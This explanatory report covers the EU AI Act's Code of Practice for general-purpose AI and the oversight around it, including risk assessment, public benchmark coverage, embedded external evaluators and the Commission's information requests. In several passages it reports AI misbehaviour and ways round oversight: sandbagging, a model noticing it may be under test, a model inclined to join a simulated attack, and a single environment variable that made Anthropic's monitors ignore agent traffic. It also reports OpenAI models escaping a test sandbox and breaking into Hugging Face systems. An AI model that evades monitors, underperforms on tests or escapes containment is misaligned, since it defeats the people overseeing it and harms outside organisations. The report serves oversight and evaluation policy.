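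Companies could build on existing work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that are relevant to individual measures in the Code's third draft. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has since written a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code but also on California's law on frontier AI, so a company could plausibly use one document for both.

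Next the provider identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
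- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider also has to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It writes scenarios for each risk it finds. In one scenario for cyber offence, a small criminal gang that could not write its own attack software before might use the model to lock the records of dozens of hospitals. In another, an experienced group that already knows how to write such software might use the model to attack a hundred targets at once. The scenarios determine how hard the testers have to try to draw out the model's capabilities.

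### Testing the model and deciding whether to proceed

The provider first gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, published research and the abilities of rival models. It then tests the model using state-of-the-art methods that suit the risk, as the Code requires, along with open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, which the Code also requires. For cyber offence, the testers might build a simulated company network and see whether the model can get from an ordinary employee's laptop to the payroll server.

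Test results depend heavily on **elicitation**, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Under the Code, testers must at least match the efforts of the attackers in the scenarios. If the experienced group could give the model hacking tools, several days of computing time and some extra training, the testers must too. Where appropriate, they also need access to a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

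Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. The tests must be reproducible, and their results must be a fair guide to what would happen outside the test environment. A simulated network with nobody defending it may make the model look more dangerous than it is, while a tight time limit may make it look safer than it is. Qualified independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider can't find any despite searching early, or the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe.

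The provider uses all this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or a probability range combined with a range of damage in euros. Providers can use whichever form the evidence supports, but the AI Office will find their estimates hard to compare.

The company decides whether to proceed using **risk tiers**, which are levels of capability defined in its framework. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached. The company in the example might put exercises for security students in tier 1, an unaided break-in at a poorly defended network in tier 2, and the discovery and use of unknown flaws in well-defended systems in tier 3. Suppose the model completes the tier 2 break-in in four runs out of ten and never manages tier 3. The framework already describes the safeguards for tier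 2, and the company has to judge whether the risk that remains with those in place is acceptable.

The company must include a safety margin when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, because better elicitation might have revealed greater capabilities, new tools might improve the model after release, and users might get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with development, release or use as planned. It must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision.

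The obvious weakness is that the company chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. It must justify both, but the Code sets no common limit for all signatories. Still, the AI Office should already have the framework when the results come in, and the company must record every change in a dated changelog entry. The changelog would therefore show if a company had raised its tier 3 threshold soon after its model reached it.

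### Safeguards and security

The company could train the model to refuse requests for attack code, filter its inputs and outputs, or offer the strongest version only to vetted security firms. The safeguards it chooses must withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning attacks, and suit the way it releases the model. For example, an output filter is of little use if anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filter.

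Theft would have the same effect as publication, so the Code also requires security measures. The provider must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and serious attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. It also counts models as possible insiders. Measures include encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them, and isolating the model so that it can't copy itself out. These security requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

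### The Model Report

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. For cyber offence, the report would give the test results, the elicitation methods, a comparison with human performance where available, and the risk both with safeguards and with the model's capabilities fully elicited. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from external evaluators, and a rough plan for developing the model over the next six months.

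The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that this formalises an existing practice, since OpenAI has published its Model Spec and Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude.

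A provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. There is no waiting period and the Commission does not have to approve anything, so officials could first read the report on launch day. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore receive the full test results on hacking three weeks after customers start using the model.

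The provider must update the report when something seriously undermines its case. For example, if it plans to give the model a new tool for working on remote computers, and the tool would materially change the risk of cyberattacks, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than a safe reference model.

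A provider can use a model as a reference if the model was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Providers therefore don't have to repeat the whole process for small or weaker models, but a reference model may never have been through the Code's tests.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. Outside researchers will often have to judge a model from what the company chooses to release.

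### Reporting serious incidents

If the hospital attack does happen, the deadline for the provider's first report depends on the harm. It runs from when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Harm | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | Within 5 days |
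| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | Within 15 days |

The company probably has five days to report the attack if it only locks records, but it has two days if the attack irreversibly disrupts the running of the hospitals. The first report covers what happened, who suffered, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed.

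Incident reporting is one of the few parts of the system where events outside the provider can contradict its own assessment. However, the reporting deadline only starts once the provider knows of or suspects an incident, and a criminal who runs downloaded weights on his own computers leaves no logs with the provider. To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for customers and others to report incidents to them.

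### How much public benchmarks cover

A provider that wanted to save money might run well-known public benchmarks and present the scores as its risk assessment. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how adequate that would be by sorting 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks according to the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The largest benchmark was MMLU, which consists mainly of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, a test of social bias.

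Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts, to label the full set. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A question could count towards several categories.

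Most of the questions the researchers counted (104,640) tested for "hallucination", or whether a model gets facts wrong. Another 56,249 tested for discriminatory bias, and only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities. The researchers then added up the questions in the categories they judged relevant to each of the Code's four main risks.

| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the central abilities |
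|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 on such capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |

The percentages in the middle column overstate how well the benchmarks cover these risks. Of the 1,595 questions counted for cyber offence, 1,353 concern "lawlessness", and the same 1,353 also count towards the chemical and biological total. Most of the 844 questions for loss of control are about misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that these mainly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The 88.2% for manipulation is also misleading, because it consists almost entirely of questions on factual errors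 and bias, and a model that answers all of them correctly can still be very good at persuading people.

The study left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that its own survey found in the public documents of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its figure of 17 understates what companies disclosed. It lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, while the final Code lists 14 and ten. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Even allowing for these limits, 31 questions about hacking would not meet the Code's requirement that tests suit the risk.

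### Testing since August 2025

The benchmark figures describe the question sets that developers commonly cited in mid-2025 and are not a guide to how companies test their newest models. The biggest change is that more models now act as agents. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that benchmark scores alone are not a sufficient basis for trust, and that agents need to be assessed on their whole sequence of actions. If an agent does something dangerous on the way to a correct answer, a test that checks only the answer would miss it.

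Their framework gives each system eight separate ratings from 0 to 4, so that a strong result in one area can't hide a weak one in another. An agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets 0 for safety, whatever its other scores. A benchmark result doesn't count if 40% or more of the test questions have leaked into the training data. The framework is still a proposal, and Raza and colleagues say the next step is to test it in practice. For language models that only answer questions, they still recommend MMLU and two other benchmarks from the Bench-2-CoP study as one part of a larger assessment.

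Realistic tests have also become riskier to run. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites experts who said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrated both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. A provider that gives a model hacking tools and several days to use them must make sure the model can't reach a real network. This makes good cyber evaluations more expensive and gives companies a defensible reason to run weaker ones.

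### The objection that providers mark their own work

Critics can object that the company controls almost every step above. It writes the framework, defines the tiers, chooses the tests and the outside testers, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reports on all this itself. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Soares writes that the first months of enforcement will help determine whether the Act creates real accountability or remains largely a set of obligations "on paper".

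Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that it carries more weight when someone can check it and punish false claims. Soares puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can now investigate providers and order them to make changes. Under the Code, signatories must keep documentation for at least ten years after release, and external evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received. The Code also suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not be in charge of research or products.

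This reply addresses the risk of lying well, because a company that invented its results would be creating evidence against itself, and its staff would know. It works less well against a poor test that the company reports honestly. If the testers gave the model two hours in the simulated network when real attackers would give it two weeks, every sentence in the Model Report could be true and the conclusion could still be wrong, and only a reader who understands such tests would notice.

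The five random samples let officials see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because the test software crashed. But if a model did something dangerous in 1% of runs and the company's automatic scoring missed it, the chance that five random samples would include such a run is only 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With 300 samples, it would be about 95%. The AI Office can ask a signatory for a sufficiently large number of samples. It would have to do so to catch a case like this, and then find people to read them.

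Civil society groups have therefore concentrated on getting the Commission to use its powers. Before enforcement began, researchers and organisations including SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to do so. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Commission to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning of either yet.

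## Independent external evaluators and embedded evaluation

A provider is unlikely to notice that a test it designed is weak, even if it reports the test honestly, but an outsider might. How much an outsider can do depends on who appointed them and what they may see and publish. A provider can hire independent external evaluators to meet the Code of Practice, and the Commission can appoint experts to test a model on its behalf. A provider can also let evaluators work inside the company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The AI Office calls this embedded evaluation.

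| | Hired to meet the Code | Appointed by the Commission | Embedded in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Usually the provider | The Commission | The company, or the evaluator from its own funds |
| Who sets the scope? | Provider and evaluator, within the Code's minimum | The Commission | Company and evaluator, by agreement |
| Who sees the results? | The provider, then the AI Office with the Model Report | The Commission | The company first, then others as the contract allows |
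| Who may publish? | Depends on the contract | The Commission, within its confidentiality duties | Depends on the contract, often after hard bargaining |

An embedded team could also satisfy the Code if it is qualified and tests the model for the relevant risk. Only the Commission's experts can rely on a legal power to get access. Other evaluators depend on what the company agrees to, although signatories of the Code have promised to provide adequate access.

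### The Code's rule and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). These evaluations add to the provider's own. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models, so the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model might hire a security firm for cyber offence and a different group for biological weapons. Evaluators must also keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets.

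The provider has to give outside evaluators, like its own testers, adequate access, information, time and other resources. For the hacking tests, that could include the helpful-only version of the model. The Code's guideline of 20 business days also applies to outside evaluators. A company that wants their results before launch must therefore hand over a nearly finished model about a month earlier, and further training after that could make the results out of date.

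Under one of two exceptions, a provider doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is at least as safe as a reference model on that risk. The provider makes this comparison itself, so a company that underestimates its model's risk may also skip the outside evaluation that would have corrected the mistake.

The other exception is for a provider that searches early and still finds no suitable evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable for a new field with few specialists, but a search can also fail because the provider offers too little money or insists on a contract that no independent evaluator would sign. The AI Office would need to look at the terms the provider offered as well as the outcome of the search.

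The AI Office connects outside evaluators to the provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but Article 55 does not mention them. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its internal tests are enough.

### How the AI Office would score evaluators

The terms "adequately qualified" and "independent" are open to interpretation, so the AI Office proposed a scoring system at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the workshop. The office had already been building a Network of Evaluators through workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, according to the Commission's invitation to the July event.

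The proposal covers two kinds of qualification:

- **Domain expertise.** Someone who judges whether a model can break into a hospital network needs to understand network security.
- **Evaluation skill.** The evaluator must also be able to design a test that brings out what the model can do. An excellent biologist may have no experience of this.

It also requires independence from the provider in three respects:

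- **Management.** The provider should have no managerial influence over the evaluator. A provider's executive on the evaluator's board would be an obvious problem.
- **Finance.** The provider should have no financial influence either. This is awkward when the provider pays for the test, and more so when it is the evaluator's largest customer.
- **Operations.** The provider should not steer the work itself, for example by choosing which test runs count.

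Participants asked for clarification of the scoring system and commented on how to score financial and management independence. The European Commission describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns, and says its views may change as the field develops. Financial independence is hard to score because a strict rule against payment from providers would exclude most commercial testers, while a lax one would let firms evaluate the clients they depend on most for income.

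Virkkunen told Polish television that the Commission had also sent providers instructions for external evaluations along with its requests for information, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. She explained that advanced models are increasingly hard to assess, so evaluators need talent, expertise and enough time. The instructions do not appear to be public. They may overlap with the July proposal, but she did not say so.

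### What the AI Office means by embedding

On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified, independent outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents so they can assess systemic risks over an extended period.

Most of the practical questions are still open:

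- **Qualifications:** what embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline criteria from July, how to credit confidential work, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators in public tiers.
- **Access:** whether it should extend to internal-only models, training data, deployment logs and incident records, and how to settle disputes about widening the scope.
- **Duration:** whether evaluators should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals.
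- **Publication:** what evaluators may publish, including about access the company refused, and on what grounds and for how long a provider may redact or delay it.
- **Rotation:** whether individual evaluators should rotate, and whether they need a cooling-off period.

The workshop does not oblige any provider to host evaluators. But the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluation methods, and the AI Office says it wants opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". If the Office comes to regard embedding as the best available method for some risks, signatories may find it harder to justify relying only on short external tests.

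### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices, where they stayed for six days instead of the planned two.

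In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside reviewers ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access.

The companies soon clashed with evaluators over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information,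 not to approve the full text of reports.

One such new firm is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR is separately investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

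OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An employee doing similar work would presumably not have to negotiate access this way.

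Apollo's part is the clearest example of such an agreement. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding only because it is unfavourable.

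Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These are private agreements, so the AI Office has no automatic role in them. It could still learn of an important finding through the Code. A signatory has to update its Model Report if embedded evaluators discover something that seriously undermines its case for a model on the EU market.

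### Where the proposals differ

The AI Office refers applicants to three proposals: the paper by Charnock and colleagues for GovAI, a set of principles from Apollo, and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and more than 200 people have signed the letter.

The proposals for embedded evaluation agree on the general idea but differ in how much they specify. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to host several organisations, each with deep expertise in its own area, and to let them disagree publicly with each other and with company staff. Charnock and colleagues similarly want teams to have the necessary range of expertise between them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only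 the risk of losing control of models that covertly work against their developers.

The designs differ most in how much access they give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. The company would have to grant requests for further access unless it had a specific reason to refuse. Evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned.

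Apollo Research would instead start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This gives evaluators a clear task and makes unsupported claims hard to hide. But a developer might never make a claim about the thing that later goes wrong. Open-ended access could reveal such a problem, but it is more expensive and makes it harder to tell when an assessment is complete.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be embedded continuously, because models, tools and permissions change from week to week. They accept periodic reviews only as a temporary measure. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long compared with earlier pilots, but still have an end date.

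The AI Evaluator Forum and GovAI proposals would both give evaluators full editorial control. GovAI's proposal also calls for a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. The Forum also wants evaluators to disclose the terms of the evaluation and what access they had.

To protect independence, the Forum rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, that do other significant business with the company, or whose pay depends on their findings. Charnock and colleagues also discuss rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Rotation would reduce the risk that evaluators grow too close to the company's staff, but each replacement would have to learn the company's systems.

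### Whether short tests miss serious risks

External evaluators usually test a nearly finished model by sending it prompts over the internet. Advocates of embedded evaluation point to the limits of this approach. Apollo Research argues that testing the final model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing its own goals. Warning signs may appear during training and then disappear as the model learns to hide them.

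Charnock and colleagues report that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. They also cite an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

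However, this is mostly evidence that evaluators need to see more, which doesn't always require a longer stay. METR found real weaknesses at Anthropic in only three weeks. GovAI's paper acknowledges that ordinary remote access is typically enough to test what a finished model can do. A longer stay matters most for systems that keep changing after the evaluators leave.

Embedding evaluators in a company also doesn't remove the limits of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Examining the company's real systems reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

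### Whether employee-like access would reveal them

METR's pilot is the best evidence that embedded evaluation can find flaws in a company's monitoring. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting on the computer where an agent runs, made Anthropic's software misclassify the agent's traffic, so the monitors ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left the work of some subordinate agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

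The investigation at OpenAI was less reassuring. METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Being on site helped them notice the gaps and ask again, but OpenAI still decided what to hand over.

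Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could miss what the staff know even if they have all the formal permissions they need.

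### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Supporters of embedded evaluation point to nuclear power and banking. In the United States, the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and banking supervisors keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. These examples show that people can inspect a company from the inside for years. But those inspectors work for a public authority, and the company can't replace them with more lenient ones. The comparison is therefore a much better argument for embedding officials than for embedding evaluators whom a company chooses and can decline to invite back.

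METR and Redwood have described this pressure. They stood by their conclusions about the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually received, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their first-hand account of work on a real report is better evidence of this pressure than any list of funders.

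In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's members are closely tied to the industry through donors and through staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says that the employment check in the Forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his main example, the company offers a hypothetical evaluator a much better-paid job during the assessment.

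These connections don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and Charnock and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with past ties would leave too few experts. The job-offer problem, at least, has a familiar remedy in cooling-off periods, which apply to some American bank examiners. Bak-Coleman's criticism still matters for the AI Office, which cites the Forum's letter as a model.

Anthropic's first choice looks hard to reconcile even with the Forum's minimum conditions. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Under the AI Office's proposed criteria, Faculty might have strong technical skills and still score poorly on financial independence.

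### Whether there are enough evaluators

The shortage of qualified evaluators is probably the weakest part of the case for independent external evaluation. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop after a public call, and the Forum has only twelve members. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified and that those organisations may have to divert staff from research and pre-release testing.

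Apollo's pilot uses six people for one company and one type of risk. If ten providers each hosted a team of that size for each of the Code's four main risks, this would require roughly 240 evaluators at any one time, before allowing for rotation. The number could be lower, since one team might cover several risks, but it would still be large for a field in which METR's first embedded assessment had one staff member.

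Demand may attract more evaluators, but only if someone pays them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Large consultancies could supply staff quickly, but they are the firms most likely to have other business with AI companies. Non-profits have fewer such conflicts but far fewer staff. If the best non-profits embed their staff in AI labs, providers may find it easier to invoke the Code's exception for those that can't find a suitable evaluator.

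## Requests for information and their first use

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and answers from the provider of a GPAI model. This lets the AI Office question what a provider has reported without using its own or outside evaluators. As of early December 2026, requesting information was the only formal power over such models that the Commission had publicly said it was using.

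### What the Commission can ask, and who has to answer

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as technical documentation and records of adversarial tests. It can also request any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model reports that the model never managed a tier 3 cyberattack, and an official notices that every attempt ended after two hours. The Commission could request the full transcripts and ask why the testers stopped when they did and how many runs they left out of the results. It would have more trouble using Article 91 to make the provider repeat the test over two weeks, because the article covers information, and a result that doesn't exist yet is hard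 to describe as information the provider is withholding.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from the model's provider. If a security firm ran a test for the provider, the Commission can ask the provider about the firm's work, but it can't use Article 91 to demand the firm's own records. It also can't use Article 91 to demand records from the victim of an attack, though it can ask the provider about the attack.

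The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. This step is optional, so a provider can't cite the lack of a dialogue as a reason to refuse to answer. In practice, the European Commission prefers to start with its technical compliance dialogues.

In a request for information, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum time for a reply. The provider or its representative must supply the information. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they submit.

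The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request for information if the panel gives proper reasons and needs the information for its work. The Commission may decline, and the panel can't send requests itself.

A provider that ignores a request or gives a bad answer risks a fine under Article 101, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The breach has to be intentional or negligent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), or Procedural Regulation, sets the procedure for Commission evaluations and for fines. It also allows the Commission to reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

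These penalties work best when somebody can check the answers. If a company leaves out a failed test that only four of its engineers know about, the Commission will probably learn of it only if one of them reports it.

### Why a "simple" request is still compulsory

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, says the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase has a technical meaning elsewhere in the AI Act. When the AI Office supervises an AI *system* under Article 75, it can send either a simple request or a request by decision. As the Mondaq article explains, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about a system. If it does, it can be fined only for an incorrect or misleading reply. With a request by decision, it can also be fined for an incomplete one.

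The rules for simple requests about systems don't carry over to GPAI models, because the Digital Omnibus left the articles on those models unchanged. Article 91 has no separate category for simple requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, so a GPAI provider has to answer its letter. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

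The title most likely means that the Commission sent an ordinary letter rather than adopting a formal decision. The Procedural Regulation does provide for a formal decision on access to a model.

A provider that didn't reply could argue that the title misled it, which might affect whether it was negligent. It could also argue that the Act requires the Commission to warn recipients about fines for bad answers, but not about fines for giving no answer. A court might reduce a fine for these reasons, but neither removes the duty to reply.

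Whether the recipient had to answer depends mostly on the legal basis stated in the letter. If the Commission relied on Article 91, an answer was mandatory. A question about ChatGPT as a system could rest on Article 75 instead, and then answering might be voluntary. The letters aren't public, so it isn't possible to rule out that some of them mixed the two legal bases.

### The requests of August 2026

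Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while the Mondaq article dates them to 29 August. At least some went out before the later date, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August and that the Commission spoke about them again on 1 September, which is a likely source of the confusion. The best date is therefore 24 August, which comes from Mätzler, whose clients are in the group that received the letters.

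The Commission said that it had written to more than 30 companies, which Borak places in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later told TVN24 that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 others had received questions on copyright and training data. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's total. The Mondaq article says that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, but that figure is probably the total for both sets of questions.

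The safety requests covered three subjects, according to the same article:

- how the company protects its models against physical, human and AI-related threats;
- how it uses independent external evaluators;
- how it monitors its models once they are on the market.

These are reasonable first questions because companies can answer them from existing records and the Commission can compare the answers. If ten companies described how they hire outside testers, the Commission could quickly see which does the least. According to ECO's Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen described the use of external experts as an obligation under the AI Act, though strictly the requirement is in the Code of Practice, not the Act.

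The Commission sent the copyright requests to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked them for the summary and an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. Such replies will help authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work, but will be of little use in judging whether a model is dangerous.

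Mätzler describes the division slightly differently, saying that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on Article 55. This suggests that some of the 10 companies also had to answer questions about their basic duties.

The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. According to the Swiss news agency AWP, she said warnings from within the industry that AI could wipe out humanity might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

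### The 2026 incidents from the EU's side

The August questions were general, but the Commission sent them after a summer in which AI models had repeatedly attacked real organisations during tests. The two best-known cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. ECO reports that there were two models, running as more than 700 agents that worked together on the attack.

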